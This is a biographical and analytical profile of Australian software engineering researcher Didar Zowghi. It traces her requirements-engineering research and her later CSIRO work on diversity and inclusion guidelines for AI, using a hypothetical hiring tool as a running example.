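# Didar Zowghi: a career from requirements engineering to diversity and inclusion in AI

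## Who is Didar Zowghi, and how did she become a professor of software engineering?

Didar Zowghi is a software engineering researcher in Australia. Since January 2022 she has led research on diversity and inclusion in artificial intelligence at Data61, the digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Before that she spent more than twenty years at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). She brought the methods of requirements engineering into the debate on responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI in line with stated ethical principles and the law. In July 2026 she and her colleague Muneera Bano became finalists for an Australian Museum Eureka Prize. CSIRO credited them with treating diversity and inclusion in AI as an engineering problem (*Solutions-led science recognised among 2026 Eureka Prize finalists*, 2026).

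### What requirements engineers do

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or of a quality or limit it must respect. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with finding out, writing down, checking and managing requirements. Some people call much the same work business analysis, according to STEM Women's *Didar Zowghi*, a profile in a directory of Australian women in science and technology. The profile describes the work as "communication rich", and much of the job is indeed talking to people.

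Suppose a company's personnel manager asks for a tool that reads each job applicant's CV, scores it against the records of past employees who did well, and passes the top fifty to a human. The developers write this down, build the tool, and confirm that it meets every requirement in the document. Then a well-qualified applicant who spent four years caring for a parent gets a low score, because hardly anyone in the old records had such a gap. Another applicant, who is blind, cannot get through the online form with a screen reader. The tool does everything in the document, but the developers made a mistake before they built it, by asking only the manager what she needed.

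In requirements engineering, a stakeholder is anyone who uses, builds, pays for or regulates a system, or whom the system affects. Job applicants are stakeholders in a hiring tool, even though they have no say in buying it. Elicitation means finding out what people need from a system, for example through interviews, workshops or observation. If the developers had interviewed some applicants, they might have found another requirement, such as a rule that a gap in employment must not lower a score. They could then have added it to the document and tested for it.

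Omissions of this kind cost little to fix while the system exists only on paper, but much more afterwards. The editorial of the *AJIS Special Issue* (1999) on requirements engineering cited empirical studies that found requirements errors to be the most numerous in the software life cycle and the slowest and most expensive to correct.

Real hiring software has failed in ways that resemble the example. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a paper based on a survey of AI practitioners, discusses a recruitment tool that Amazon dropped because it systematically discriminated against women in male-dominated roles. In CSIRO's *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* (August 2026), Bano and Zowghi point to a current American lawsuit that accuses the software company Workday of screening out job applicants on grounds that include age, disability and race. Workday denies the accusation. Neither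 case proves that better elicitation would have prevented the harm. A tool can also go wrong because of the data it learns from, even if someone carefully wrote down its purpose.

By 2023, researchers had done little work on applicants with disabilities. *Challenges and Solutions in AI for All* (2023), a review of 48 papers, lists, among other problems, that disability requirements for recruitment AI are difficult to analyse and that such systems are biased against disabled people. Both entries come from a single paper.

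### From Iran to Honeywell

Zowghi described her early years in an interview when she joined CSIRO, published as *Meet Prof Didar Zowghi, Software Engineer for AI* (Donnellan, 2022). As a child she took electrical appliances apart at home and put them back together. She finished high school in Iran, specialising in mathematics and sciences, and went to England for A levels, the examinations English students take before university. Her college happened to offer computer science, and she took it alongside mathematics because calculators had fascinated her since childhood and she wanted to know how computers worked.

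Brave Feminine Leadership gives a less smooth account in its notes to a podcast episode with her, in which a young woman from Tehran could not study physics in the UK because her English was not good enough, and heard that computer science "had its own language". Both accounts can be true, since the physics course may have been closed to her and the computing course may have delighted her. It is unclear from the notes, which are a short promotional summary, whether this happened at the college or when she applied to university.

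She went on to do an honours degree in computing at the University of Essex, then joined Honeywell Information Systems as a graduate programmer. She later moved into analysis, design and software project management. According to her UTS biography, she continued to work in industry after moving to Australia and also worked as a consultant. The dates of these jobs are not public.

A systems analyst works out what an organisation needs from its software before programmers write it, so Zowghi very probably did requirements work for a living before she studied it. She told Donnellan that her fondest memories of those years were of building systems from scratch and seeing that their users were satisfied.

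### The doctorate at Macquarie

In Australia she took an MSc in computer science and then a PhD in software engineering at Macquarie University in Sydney, both with CSIRO scholarships. She has said the two degrees helped her move from industry into academia. When explaining why she joined CSIRO in 2022, she mentioned the scholarships and said she saw the job as a chance to give something back.

UTS lists Zowghi's PhD without a year, but her publications help narrow it down. In *A logical framework for modeling and reasoning about the evolution of requirements*, Zowghi and Offen (1997) gave their address as Macquarie's Joint Research Centre for Advanced Systems Engineering. Three years later, in *A requirements engineering process model based on defaults and revisions*, Zowghi (2000) was writing alone on the same problem from UTS. She therefore most likely completed the PhD in the late 1990s,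 and its most likely subject is the one both papers address, the logic of changing requirements.

Suppose the requirements document for the hiring tool says that every applicant must complete a timed video interview. Halfway through the project, someone adds that applicants with a disability may ask for a different format. The two statements conflict, but in a document with thousands of lines, nobody may notice. Zowghi and Offen proposed treating a set of requirements as a logical theory, meaning a set of starting statements together with everything that follows from them. An engineer who changes the requirements can then use logic to check that they stay consistent (no statement contradicts another) and complete (nothing necessary is missing).

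Ordinary logic is a poor fit for this because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, while clients often reverse what they said earlier. In the 2000 paper, Zowghi turned to nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. She drew on theories of default reasoning and belief revision. Default reasoning deals with assumptions that hold until there is a reason to drop them, so "every applicant does the video interview" could be treated as the normal case while still allowing exceptions. Belief revision deals with how to give up as little as possible when a new statement contradicts the old ones.

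Both came out of research in artificial intelligence. Her earliest paper in the bibliography *Didar Zowghi* also appeared at an AI conference, the 1996 meeting of the Pacific Rim series. So as a young researcher she borrowed from AI to improve requirements engineering, before she applied requirements engineering to AI.

### Twenty-one years at UTS

Zowghi joined UTS in 2000. Her first rank there is not on the public record, but UTS gives dates for most of her later positions, including her honorary posts elsewhere.

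| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Associate professor, Faculty of Information Technology | July 2004 to March 2008 |
| Associate dean for research, Faculty of Information Technology | November 2006 to June 2008 |
| Director, research centre for Human-Centred Technology Design | 2007 to 2015 |
| Professor of software engineering | March 2008 to 2021 |
| Adjunct professor, Auckland University of Technology | 2012 to 2021 |
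| Deputy dean, Graduate Research School | July 2019 to December 2021 |
| Conjoint professor, University of New South Wales | January 2022 to May 2025 |
| Emeritus professor, UTS | since November 2022 |

UTS shows Zowghi's full professorship as current in its list of appointments, but dates it from 2008 to 2021 in the biography on the same page. The biography must be right, since she left for CSIRO in January 2022.

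Zowghi became a full professor about eight years after joining UTS. While still an associate professor, she became associate dean for research, overseeing the research of a whole faculty. The following year she also took charge of the research centre, which studied how to design technology around the people who use it. For a few months in 2008 she held the professorship and both of these posts at once. She also headed the Department of Software Engineering at some point, though UTS does not say when. The two career moments she singled out to Donnellan were her promotion to full professor "in a male dominated field" and an award for service to her research community.

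Some of her work in these years is not in the dated list. PPI's *Didar Zowghi* (2009), an entry submitted to an online directory for systems engineers, lists her as director of a Requirements Engineering Research Laboratory and leader of a research group called RE@UTS. It also lists her as co-director of a centre for object technology, a way of building programs from self-contained units that hold both data and the operations on it.

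By September 2017, Zowghi had won more than $2.5 million in competitive grants from the Australian Research Council, according to Scimex's profile for journalists, *Professor Didar Zowghi*. By the time she was deputy dean, her funding from all sources exceeded $3 million, according to STEM Women, including grants for joint work with China. She did much of the research inside Australian software companies, studying how their staff worked.

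Her last post at UTS was in the Graduate Research School, which is responsible for the university's research degrees. The post suited her because she had supervised master's and doctoral students throughout her academic career. When Donnellan asked her for the highlights of that career, she put teaching and supervision first, and spoke warmly of attending graduation ceremonies with her students' families and seeing colleagues she had mentored win promotion.

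### Women in Engineering and IT

Zowghi also directed Women in Engineering and IT, a programme the university started in 1981. Women then made up less than two per cent of its engineering enrolments, according to UTS's *Women engineering their futures* (2022). The programme's staff run outreach in high schools. UTS's *Engineering and IT should not be limited by gender* also lists support for women and gender-diverse students during their degrees, partnerships with industry and government, and research on what helps.

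UTS gives no dates for her term as director. She held the post in September 2017, when Scimex last updated its profile of her. Her successor seems to have been the physicist and engineer Arti Agrawal, who joined UTS as director in January 2018, according to GalTalksTech's *Arti Agrawal* (2020). Zowghi's term would then have ended around the end of 2017, but its start date is unknown.

It is also hard to say how much the programme achieved under her, because there is no separate figure for her years as director. In an application for a gender-equity award, UTS (2024) reported that women made up only 17 per cent of students in her faculty, Engineering and IT, by 2016, and that their share had stagnated over two decades. The figure from 1981 covers engineering alone, so the two figures don't show a trend. In 2022 Zowghi said she was proud of how far "we" had come in the last two decades in attracting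 female students to science and technology. She may well be right about the wider picture, since she was speaking of those fields in general and of a period that ran five or six years past the UTS analysis.

### Honorary posts

Zowghi has held adjunct and conjoint titles, which universities give to people whose main job is elsewhere, and the title of emeritus professor, which they give to some people who have left. In 2017, alongside the Auckland post, she was a member of the affiliated global faculty of the Baha'i Institute for Higher Education, which teaches Bahá'í students whom Iran bars from its universities. In 2009, she had published a paper on teaching requirements engineering to such students.

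Zowghi became a conjoint professor at the University of New South Wales in 2022, but the sources differ on whether she still holds the post. CSIRO's *Prof Didar Zowghi* and the conference site Researchr list no end date, which suggests the appointment is current, while UTS lists it as running from 3 January 2022 to 2 May 2025. The UTS dates are the better guide. UTS did mistakenly leave her old professorship without an end date, but that is a common oversight, and someone is unlikely to enter an exact end date by accident. None of these profiles gives an end date for her emeritus title at UTS, which she has held since 30 November 2022.

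## What did she contribute to requirements engineering?

Before she moved to CSIRO, Zowghi worked mostly on two problems, faulty requirements and poor communication. She started with logical methods for catching requirements that contradict one another or leave something out. Logic can't fix people's failure to tell each other what they need, so from the early 2000s she also studied how developers, managers and users talk to each other.

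### Keeping requirements consistent as they change

At Macquarie, Zowghi and Offen had treated a set of requirements as a logical theory that changes over time. Zowghi took the idea further with Vincenzo Gervasi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa. Zowghi and Gervasi (2003) began *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution* with the difficulty of checking completeness. An engineer can look for contradictions by reading the requirements themselves, but to find out whether something is missing, she has to compare them with something outside the document.

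Their solution was to compare each version with the one before it. The chain starts with a plain statement of what the customer's business needs. Each time the engineer rewrites the requirements (R) or learns more about the setting in which the system will work (D, for "domain"), she makes two checks:

- Consistency: (Rᵢ₊₁ ∪ Dᵢ₊₁) ⊭ ⊥. The new requirements and the known facts do not contradict one another.
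- Completeness: (Rᵢ₊₁ ∪ Dᵢ₊₁) ⊨ (Rᵢ ∪ Dᵢ). Together they still guarantee everything in the previous version.

If each version guarantees the one before it, the last version guarantees the first. So an engineer who passes both checks at each step has proved that the final specification meets the original business need, without needing one large proof at the end.

Their worked example is an automatic gate for an office building. The security officer wants only authorised people to get in, and the engineer decides to use swipe cards. Later the officer adds that anyone may enter in an emergency, which leaves the engineer with these two lines:

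- In an emergency, the gate must be open.
- If nobody swipes an authorised card, the gate must be locked.

If there were a fire and nobody was at the card reader, the gate would have to be open and locked at once. The engineer added the first line to make the requirements complete, but it made them inconsistent. Here she can easily fix the problem by adding "unless there is an emergency" to the second line.

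The checks also catch a subtler mistake, in which a later version of the requirements takes away a right that an earlier one gave. The early version admits anyone who has an authorised card, while the later one admits only people who swipe it, so someone who has a card but hasn't swiped it loses the right to enter. Zowghi and Gervasi solved this by adding an assumption that nobody has a card until they swipe one.

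They also proposed a consistency score, which is the size of the largest set of non-conflicting statements divided by the total number of statements. If an engineer must drop one of fifty statements to remove every contradiction, the score is 0.98. They warned that the score ignores how much a contradiction matters. For example, the dropped statement could be one that locks a gate during a fire.

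The gate is a simplified case, and they did not try the method on a real company's requirements. A more serious limit is that the method does not check the customer's first statement. It would have approved the hiring tool described earlier, because the first statement left out the applicants and later checks could not have revealed the omission.

### Requirements work across continents

People need to talk to each other to get the first statement of requirements right. In *RE challenges in multi-site software development organisations*, Damian and Zowghi (2003) studied what happens when those people are on different continents. Daniela Damian spent seven months at the Sydney site of a large American software company, where she sat in on meetings, read documents and interviewed 24 people across the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Europe. A postdoctoral fellowship at UTS helped fund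 her work on the study.

Damian and Zowghi studied a company where about 120 developers in Australia and New Zealand worked on a product of about eight million lines of code. Managers in the United States gathered requests from customers around the world and negotiated with the development managers over what to put in the next release. The developers rarely dealt with customers and did not join the conference calls where the managers set priorities. One manager told them the results. On the calls, people often used the mute button, and some lost track of the discussion because the page numbers on their printouts didn't match. The two sides also used "shall" and "will" differently in written requirements. When Damian and Zowghi wrote up the study, the company was still negotiating the feature list six months after its deadline.

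They grouped the problems into eight difficulties, including low trust and delay, and traced these to poor communication, poor knowledge sharing, cultural differences and time zones. Poor communication contributed to seven of the eight.

The researchers also expected problems communicating requirements between some team leaders in New Zealand and their teams in Australia, but found no evidence of them. These people knew the product and one another well, had visited the main site, and could easily phone each other during the working day. Distance therefore seems to cause problems mainly when people don't know each other and seldom get to talk.

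The study covered a single company, and Damian sat with the developers, so she may have understood their complaints better than the American managers' views. For example, Australian staff often brought up trust, while the Americans did not see it as an issue. She tried to ask whether each problem would have arisen if everyone had worked at one site, but she had no single-site project for comparison. She and Zowghi later spent five weeks interviewing at a second company, where the interplay of culture and conflict came up again.

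They recommended meeting in person at the start of a project, using video on calls and keeping a shared record of decisions. Much of this is now normal office practice. They had no easy answer to the time difference, but suggested overlapping work shifts as one possibility.

### Choosing how to ask

In *Requirements Elicitation* (2005), Zowghi and Chad Coulin took up the more practical question of which technique an analyst should use to find out what people need. They described about twenty, many from the social sciences. The table shows their assessments of six.

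| Technique | What the analyst does | Main strength | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Questions people, with or without a fixed list | Collects a lot of information quickly | The result depends on the interviewer's skill |
| Questionnaire | Puts the same questions to many people | Reaches many stakeholders quickly | Nobody can follow up an answer or clear up a misunderstanding |
| Observation | Watches people do their normal work | Reveals how people work together | It is expensive, and people change their behaviour when watched |
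| Group work | Brings stakeholders together | Commits them and encourages cooperation | Strong personalities take over, and people hold back where politics is intense |
| Prototype | Shows people an early version | Helps people who don't know what is possible | Users get attached to it and resist other solutions |
| Introspection | Imagines what users want | Gives the analyst a starting point | It fails unless the analyst knows the users' work very well |

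Zowghi and Coulin also drew up two grids covering eight techniques. One shows which techniques suit each stage of elicitation, and the other shows which techniques work well together and which can replace each other. For instance, if a workplace is too dangerous to observe in person, an analyst can instead ask people for scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how they do a task. They advised using several techniques on almost any project. They also cited research which found that some analysts choose a technique because it is their favourite or the only one they know.

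The grids rest largely on the two authors' own reading and experience. They did not test whether analysts who follow the grids get better requirements, and they admitted that elicitation "still remains more of an art than a science". The catalogue is still useful for teaching, and the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* takes its list of techniques from it.

### Does it help to involve users?

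All this effort assumes that a system turns out better if its users have a say in it. Zowghi examined the evidence for this with Muneera Bano, then her student at UTS and later her closest collaborator on AI. *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) covers 87 empirical studies from 1980 to 2012, which they searched for, selected and analysed by a procedure fixed in advance. Of these, 52 reported that involving users helped, 12 suggested that it did harm, and 23 were uncertain.

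About 60 per cent of the studies were favourable to user involvement, compared with 36 and 37 per cent in two older and much smaller reviews. That is less support than one might expect, since many people in software had taken its value as obvious for decades. Bano and Zowghi concluded that involvement does help, but that it can cause more problems than it solves if managers handle it badly. For example, it takes time and money, and users may expect too much or resist a change to the way they work.

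The studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. Some researchers called users "involved" if the system mattered to them personally, and others only if they took part in the work. Even taking part can mean anything from paying for the system to giving advice that the developers ignore. Bano and Zowghi found no convincing evidence on how much involvement is best, or at which stage of a project it helps most.

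Their count is a rough guide. Small and large surveys count equally in it, and surveys supplied more than half of the favourable results. The most common measure of success was user satisfaction, and people may well rate a system more favourably if they helped to design it. When Zowghi and her co-author disagreed about including a study, Zowghi decided as the supervisor, so the second opinion was not fully independent. However, another team's statistical analysis of 58 studies, 41 of which were in this review, also found a positive effect.

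Bano and Zowghi left "stakeholder" out of their search terms because not every stakeholder uses the system. This was sensible for their question, but as a result the review contains little about people affected by a system they never use.

By then they were also running their own case studies, for which they had 57 interview transcripts. In one, they followed a single software project for three years with Francesca da Rimini, a colleague at UTS. They found that satisfied users contributed a good deal to the project's success, even though it missed its schedule and budget goals. Users who were happy with their part in the project also tended to be happy with the system, and vice versa. One project can't show how common this is, but it does explain how a late, over-budget project can still count as a success with its users. Bano, Zowghi and da Rimini also looked at who holds power in such projects.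 In their 2018 case study, *Power and Politics of User Involvement in Software Development*, they noted that few researchers had examined the politics of involving users.

### Learning to interview

Zowghi and Bano also worked with Alessio Ferrari and Paola Spoletini on elicitation interviews. An answer in these interviews can be ambiguous without the analyst or the interviewee noticing. For example, a manager who asks for "experienced" applicants may mean years in the same job, while the analyst assumes she means years in the industry. Exaly, a citation index, lists two papers from 2017 and 2018 on reviewing an interview to find such ambiguities.

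In 2018 the group studied the mistakes beginners make in interviews, and the paper won a distinguished research paper award at that year's main requirements conference. They then built a training method called SaPeer, in which students play the parts in an interview, assess their own performance and review each other's. In a later version, students also swap roles. The exercise is easier than a real interview because a student who plays a customer has no real business to run. In 2019 Zowghi co-wrote a paper on the general problem of how authentic a software engineering course can be.

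She had used role play in teaching long before this and written about what she learned from it. She and Gervasi had also suggested teaching with their consistency checks, so that students could see how easily a new requirement can contradict an old one.

### Contact-tracing apps

In 2021 Bano, Zowghi, Ferrari and another colleague published *The Rise and Fall of COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps*, which Researchr lists among that year's research papers at the requirements conference. The subtitle refers to "NFRs" colliding with the pandemic. NFRs are non-functional requirements, which specify how well or within what limits a system must work, such as how private or easy to use it must be.

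Contact-tracing apps record which phones have been near each other, so that health officials can warn people who may have caught the virus. The more an app records, the more officials can learn and the less privacy users have. But the app is useless if people distrust it and refuse to install it. The requirements to inform officials and to protect privacy both apply all the time, so adding an "unless" can't resolve the conflict the way it did for the gate. Someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

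Zowghi had worked on such conflicts for over a decade. She had published a framework for managing the tension between security and ease of use in 2010, and a catalogue of conflicts among non-functional requirements in 2011. She then studied similar conflicts in the apps, which governments wanted whole populations to use.

### Running the field's main conference

According to CSIRO, Zowghi has served since 1998 on the programme committee of the field's leading conference, the International Requirements Engineering Conference of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Committee members read submitted papers and recommend which to accept. This gives them a good deal of influence over what the field reads, because computing researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

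She was general chair in 2010, with overall responsibility for the conference, including its organisers and budget. As programme chair in 2015, she oversaw the reviewing and choice of papers. From 2016 to 2018 she chaired the steering committee, which oversees the conference from year to year and typically chooses who will host and run it. Chairs share decisions with others, so it is hard to credit any particular one to her. The year after she left the committee, she and Bano published a paper on gender disparity in the governance of software engineering conferences.

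Her later roles have focused more on helping people early in their careers. In 2021 she chaired the conference's doctoral symposium, where PhD students present unfinished research for advice, and in 2022 she was the conference's mentoring chair. In 2023 she co-chaired the doctoral symposium at the International Conference on Software Engineering, which covers the wider field. At the 2025 requirements conference, according to Researchr, she chaired sessions for new academics and gave a talk called "From Surviving to Thriving in the Trenches of Academia".

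Zowghi is also an associate editor of *IEEE Software* and the *Requirements Engineering* journal, and in 2021 she held the same post at *IET Software*. An associate editor typically finds reviewers for a paper and recommends whether the journal should publish it.

### Awards

According to CSIRO, the IEEE gave Zowghi its Lifetime Service Award in 2019 for her leadership in the requirements engineering community. When she joined Data61, she named a service award, probably this one, as a high point of her career.

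In 2022 she received the Distinguished Educator award from the IEEE Computer Society's technical council on software engineering. CSIRO gives no reason for the award, but by then she had taught and supervised for more than two decades and had published repeatedly on teaching requirements engineering. The same year she gave a keynote at the requirements conference on her "20+ years in the Trenches" of requirements education and co-presented a hands-on tutorial on SaPeer.

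### Publications and citations

Counts of her publications vary by source and date. Researchr's 2021 profile listed more than 200, and its 2025 profile more than 250, written with over 140 co-authors. CSIRO's profile still listed "over 230" in November 2025. Exaly listed only 131 papers in February 2024, with 3,345 citations. Even that list should be shorter, since it includes a review of a book she co-wrote and a study of how often to take a cholesterol drug, which is probably by someone else.

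The citation counts for single papers are more informative. On Exaly's list, the survey with Coulin had the most citations, with 251, followed by the study with Damian, with 212. A 2005 paper on how companies can judge whether they are ready to improve how they develop software, a subject outside requirements engineering proper, had 210, and the review with Bano had 191. Her work on logic drew fewer citations, with 85 for the 2003 paper with Gervasi and 53 for the one with Offen, although a 2005 paper on finding contradictions in requirements written in ordinary language reached 146. Surveys and reviews tend to attract citations because they save other researchers reading, so these counts are a better guide to which papers people found useful than to which were most original.

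## What has she done at Data61, and what does she argue about AI?

Data61 hired Zowghi in January 2022 to lead its work on software engineering for AI. Diversity and inclusion was at first only part of the job. She told Donnellan that she wanted to help define responsible AI and find ways to achieve it in practice. She also hoped to build a research team and to lead or co-lead diversity and inclusion work in national AI programmes. Besides wanting to repay CSIRO for her scholarships, she said she moved because her research fitted Data61's.

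Donnellan also asked her what she would like to see over the next one to three years. Two of her three answers were about the workforce. She wanted better training in matters such as disability and Indigenous culture, and hiring procedures with diversity built into them. The third was about products, the focus of most of her work at Data61, and included the demand that AI systems must not discriminate.

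### The team and the think tank

According to her CSIRO profile, Zowghi is now a senior principal research scientist and leads research on diversity and inclusion in AI and on requirements engineering for responsible AI. The latter involves turning ethical principles into requirements that someone can check. For example, a tester could not say whether a tool meets the principle "The hiring tool must be fair", but could check the requirement "A gap in employment must not lower a score" by submitting the same CV with and without a gap and comparing the results.

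Muneera Bano co-leads the diversity and inclusion team, according to CSIRO's *Team* page. The team was still active in the second half of 2026. CSIRO described Zowghi and Bano as its researchers when it announced their Eureka Prize nomination in July, and they published an article together on 20 August.

By September 2022 Zowghi also chaired a think tank on diversity and inclusion for the National AI Centre, a government body, then hosted by CSIRO, that promotes responsible AI adoption. The centre's director, Stela Solar, told Donnellan (2022) that Zowghi was valuable because she combined requirements engineering with experience of leading diversity programmes. The think tank's clearest known contribution was feedback on a draft of the team's definition of diversity and inclusion in AI. An undated Researchr profile describes Zowghi as the think tank's leader, but her CSIRO profile did not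 mention it in November 2025, so she may have stepped down by then.

Her team also tried to bring together other people working on the subject. It held its first symposium on 16 October 2023, two days after Australians voted against putting an Indigenous advisory body in the constitution. In *Community Building*, CSIRO's account of the symposium, the team described its work as "more crucial now than ever".

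### Defining diversity and inclusion in AI

The team's best-known product is a chapter Zowghi wrote with Francesca da Rimini, her former colleague at UTS, for a book on responsible AI. They saw two practical reasons why AI projects neglect diversity. Developers had plenty of high-level principles but few tools for applying them, and it was often unclear whose job this was.

Zowghi and da Rimini (2023), in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, define the subject as including people with diverse attributes and perspectives in AI's data, process, system and governance. They use "diversity" to mean that a group represents the differences among people. Their list of differences, taken from an international human rights treaty and Australian discrimination law, includes race, sex, language, religion, political opinion, age, disability and criminal record, and combinations of these.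 Inclusion means actively involving the "most relevant" of these people, both those who affect the system and those it affects.

No project could represent every combination on so long a list, so the words "most relevant" make the definition usable. They also give a lot of power to whoever decides who is relevant. The manager who ordered the hiring tool might think first of her own staff, who will use it every day, but under the definition she must also consider applicants, because the tool affects them too. Zowghi's 2014 review with Bano had looked only at users.

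Zowghi and da Rimini divide the AI ecosystem into five pillars and add the setting where people use the system, such as a hospital or a bank. They give 47 guidelines, sorted by pillar.

| Pillar | What it covers | Number of guidelines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Everyone who builds, uses or feels the effects of the system | 9 | Give people a safe and anonymous way to raise concerns (H4) |
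| Data | How people collect, label, store and use data | 9 | Let people opt out of data collection where possible (D3) |
| Process | The work before, during and after development | 18 | Evaluate the system on tasks that resemble its real use (P10) |
| System | The AI system in the place where people use it | 5 | Take care when predicting one person's behaviour from data about a group (S5) |
| Governance | Policies, legal compliance and the management of risk | 6 | Set a policy for collecting images of faces and bodies (G1) |

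In the chapter, Zowghi and da Rimini call their approach socio-technical, meaning that they consider a technology together with the people, organisations and society around it. Besides asking whether the hiring tool predicts job performance, as a purely technical team might, they would ask why the company wants it, who will act on its scores, and what happens to the people it rejects.

Some of the advice comes from requirements engineering. Before development starts, the team should identify the stakeholders, including people who will never use the system, and find out what they need. Zowghi and da Rimini want diverse teams, but they say in H3 that team members should not have to stand in for the communities a system affects, since people in those communities disagree with one another. A company that hires a blind developer, for example, should not assume that it has now heard from blind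 applicants.

They also argue that diversity and inclusion is more than a part of fairness, a field in which researchers mostly compare how a system treats different groups. A hiring tool whose makers never spoke to an applicant could pass men and women at the same rate, and so do well on a fairness measure, but still have a form that blind people cannot fill in.

### Three guidelines at work

H5 is about changes in the setting where people use a system. Zowghi and da Rimini take an example from a 2022 World Economic Forum report, in which developers train a medical system in large city hospitals and staff then use it in small rural ones. It may work less well there because the staff have different training, enter data of different quality, or respond to its advice differently. The developers should therefore have a procedure for noticing and adapting to such changes. For example, they could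 record how often the system is wrong at each hospital and retrain it if rural patients fare worse.

In Zowghi and Gervasi's terms, the facts about the setting have changed, so an earlier proof that the system meets its purpose may no longer hold. H5 is much less exact than their method. It sets no threshold for acting, and a small hospital may have too few patients for a problem to be detectable.

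P18 tells teams to collect demographic data from users, including age and gender identity, so that they can monitor the system for bias. The reason is simple: a company can't compare how its tool treats men and women if it doesn't know which applicants are which. It may also need to know several things about each person. In their August 2026 article for CSIRO, Bano and Zowghi pointed out that a system can look fair on each attribute separately and still disadvantage people who share several. Suppose a hiring tool gives these results:

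| Applicants | Passed by the tool |
|---|---|
| 100 younger men | 5 |
| 100 younger women | 15 |
| 100 older men | 15 |
| 100 older women | 5 |

Men and women both pass 10 per cent of the time, and so do younger and older people. But an older woman is only a third as likely to pass as an older man. The company would miss this if it recorded only sex or checked sex and age separately.

Zowghi and da Rimini warn in D2 that some people may be uncomfortable disclosing attributes such as sexuality or religion. Those who don't disclose may well be the people with the most reason to fear discrimination. If 40 applicants have a disability but only ten say so, and the tool passes 5 per cent of all applicants, even a perfectly fair tool would pass none of those ten about 60 per cent of the time. The company would therefore learn almost nothing from seeing all ten fail. If all 40 had answered, a fair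 tool would pass none of them about 13 per cent of the time, so seeing them all fail would be a much better reason to investigate.

A company can follow both D2 and P18 by making the questions voluntary, explaining why it asks them, and keeping the answers from the people who make hiring decisions. But following one guideline carefully makes the other harder to follow, and the chapter does not explain how to balance them. Zowghi had met the same kind of conflict in her work on contact-tracing apps.

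In G2, Zowghi and da Rimini tell organisations to rank the risks of bias and put the most effort into the worst ones. They say it is arguably impossible to remove all bias from an AI system, because society is biased. For example, a company with a hiring tool and a program that suggests meeting rooms should focus on the hiring tool, since a mistake there can keep someone from getting a job.

Ranking is harder when the risks are closer together. One fault might slightly lower the scores of thousands of women, while another locks twenty blind applicants out completely. If the company ranks faults by the number of people affected, it will probably fix the one affecting blind applicants later. In G4, Zowghi and da Rimini say that people from several disciplines should judge risks through discussion rather than calculation, and that stakeholders should consider vetoing a system if they foresee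 unintended harm. This protects small groups only if somebody speaks for them in the discussion, so G2 depends on the guidelines about whom to involve.

### How good are the guidelines?

Zowghi and da Rimini drew the guidelines from research reviews, reports by public bodies and other organisations, and informal conversations with specialists. They relied especially on the World Economic Forum's report and a 2022 report about bias from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. They describe the guidelines as representative and "do not claim completeness". This is a reasonable way to gather advice in a new field, but it shows only that informed people recommend these steps. The chapter reports no trial comparing teams that used the guidelines with teams that didn't, so a company can't learn from it how much harm they would prevent.

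Some of the guidelines also repeat each other. S4 and P7 have identical text, and their headings differ by only one word. Much of S3 also appears in P6, and much of S1 in P14. The repetition probably comes from the division into five pillars, because testing a model for bias is both a step in a process and a check on a system. Zowghi and da Rimini also said research on bias was out of scope, since others had already written detailed guidelines on it, but seven of their own guidelines have "bias" in the heading.

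A more practical problem is that most of the guidelines cover what a team should do but not how. "Practise inclusive problem identification" (P1), for example, is hard to put on a project schedule. Zowghi and da Rimini kept the advice general so that it would suit any kind of AI system, and they referred readers to a catalogue of methods in the same book. One of these methods is the ethical user story. A user story is a one-sentence requirement that names a kind of person, what that person wants, and why. For the hiring tool, a team could write a story specific enough to build and test, such as "As an applicant who is blind, I want a form that works with my screen reader, so that I can apply without help."

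CSIRO later made the guidelines easier to use. The web version, *Defining diversity and inclusion in AI*, suggests which job roles should be responsible for each guideline, which deals with part of the confusion over responsibility criticised in the chapter. The team's later work included empirical studies and a bank of questions for organisations to ask about their own systems.

### What the government did with them

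It is an overstatement to say, as Brave Feminine Leadership does in its notes to the 2025 podcast, that Australia's national framework for AI in government "incorporated" the guidelines. The framework is the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*, which the federal, state and territory governments wrote together and published on 21 June 2024. Assurance here means checking, and being able to show, that a government's use of AI is safe and responsible.

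The framework mentions the guidelines in an "In focus" box in its chapter on human-centred values. The box describes them in two sentences and directs readers to CSIRO's website for more, but doesn't require anyone to follow them. Other boxes introduce work by bodies such as the Australian Human Rights Commission and Victoria's information commissioner.

Just before the box, the governments say that they should involve people with different lived experiences, including marginalisation, throughout the life of an AI project. This is close to what Zowghi recommends, but it may not have come from her. The framework lists the publications the governments drew on for its practices, and the list includes two other CSIRO publications but not the guidelines. A mention in a document that all of Australia's governments agreed on is still useful, because it brings the guidelines to the attention of officials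 who might never read a book on responsible AI.

### Who is left out?

In her first interview at Data61, Zowghi said that AI systems have biases built into them "mainly because of a lack of diversity and inclusion". She has kept to this view. In August 2026, she and Bano wrote that people choose what data to collect, how to label it and how much risk to accept long before an AI system produces anything. They want companies to examine those decisions after a failure and ask who was missing when they were made. Zowghi also wrote about the subject for business readers in a November 2023 SmartCompany opinion piece on AI recruitment, co-written with Annika Kaabel.

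Her argument is strongest where a team overlooks a need that the people affected could easily have described, such as a form that works with a screen reader. It is weaker where the harm comes from old data. The makers of the hiring tool would learn from interviews with applicants that career gaps matter, but the interviews would not add more carers to the company's old personnel records. Somebody would still have to rebalance the data or change the model. Bano and Zowghi accept that such technical work matters, but they complain that engineers often treat bias as a property of the model when much of it starts elsewhere.

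They recommend that AI engineers learn some social science to understand where bias comes from, and that companies test whether a system's benefits and errors are spread fairly across different groups. They also suggest making a named person accountable for reviewing risks and responding to incidents after a system goes live.

In the September 2022 interview, Zowghi also said that testing, research and expertise "alone are not enough" to make AI responsible, inclusive, safe and secure. She said that people with different experiences must take part at every stage and that developers must listen to them. A requirements engineer has good reason to think so, since tests rarely catch a need that nobody wrote down. But consultation can't replace testing, because applicants who can say what they need from the tool still can't tell from their own rejections that it passes older women at a third of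 the rate for older men.

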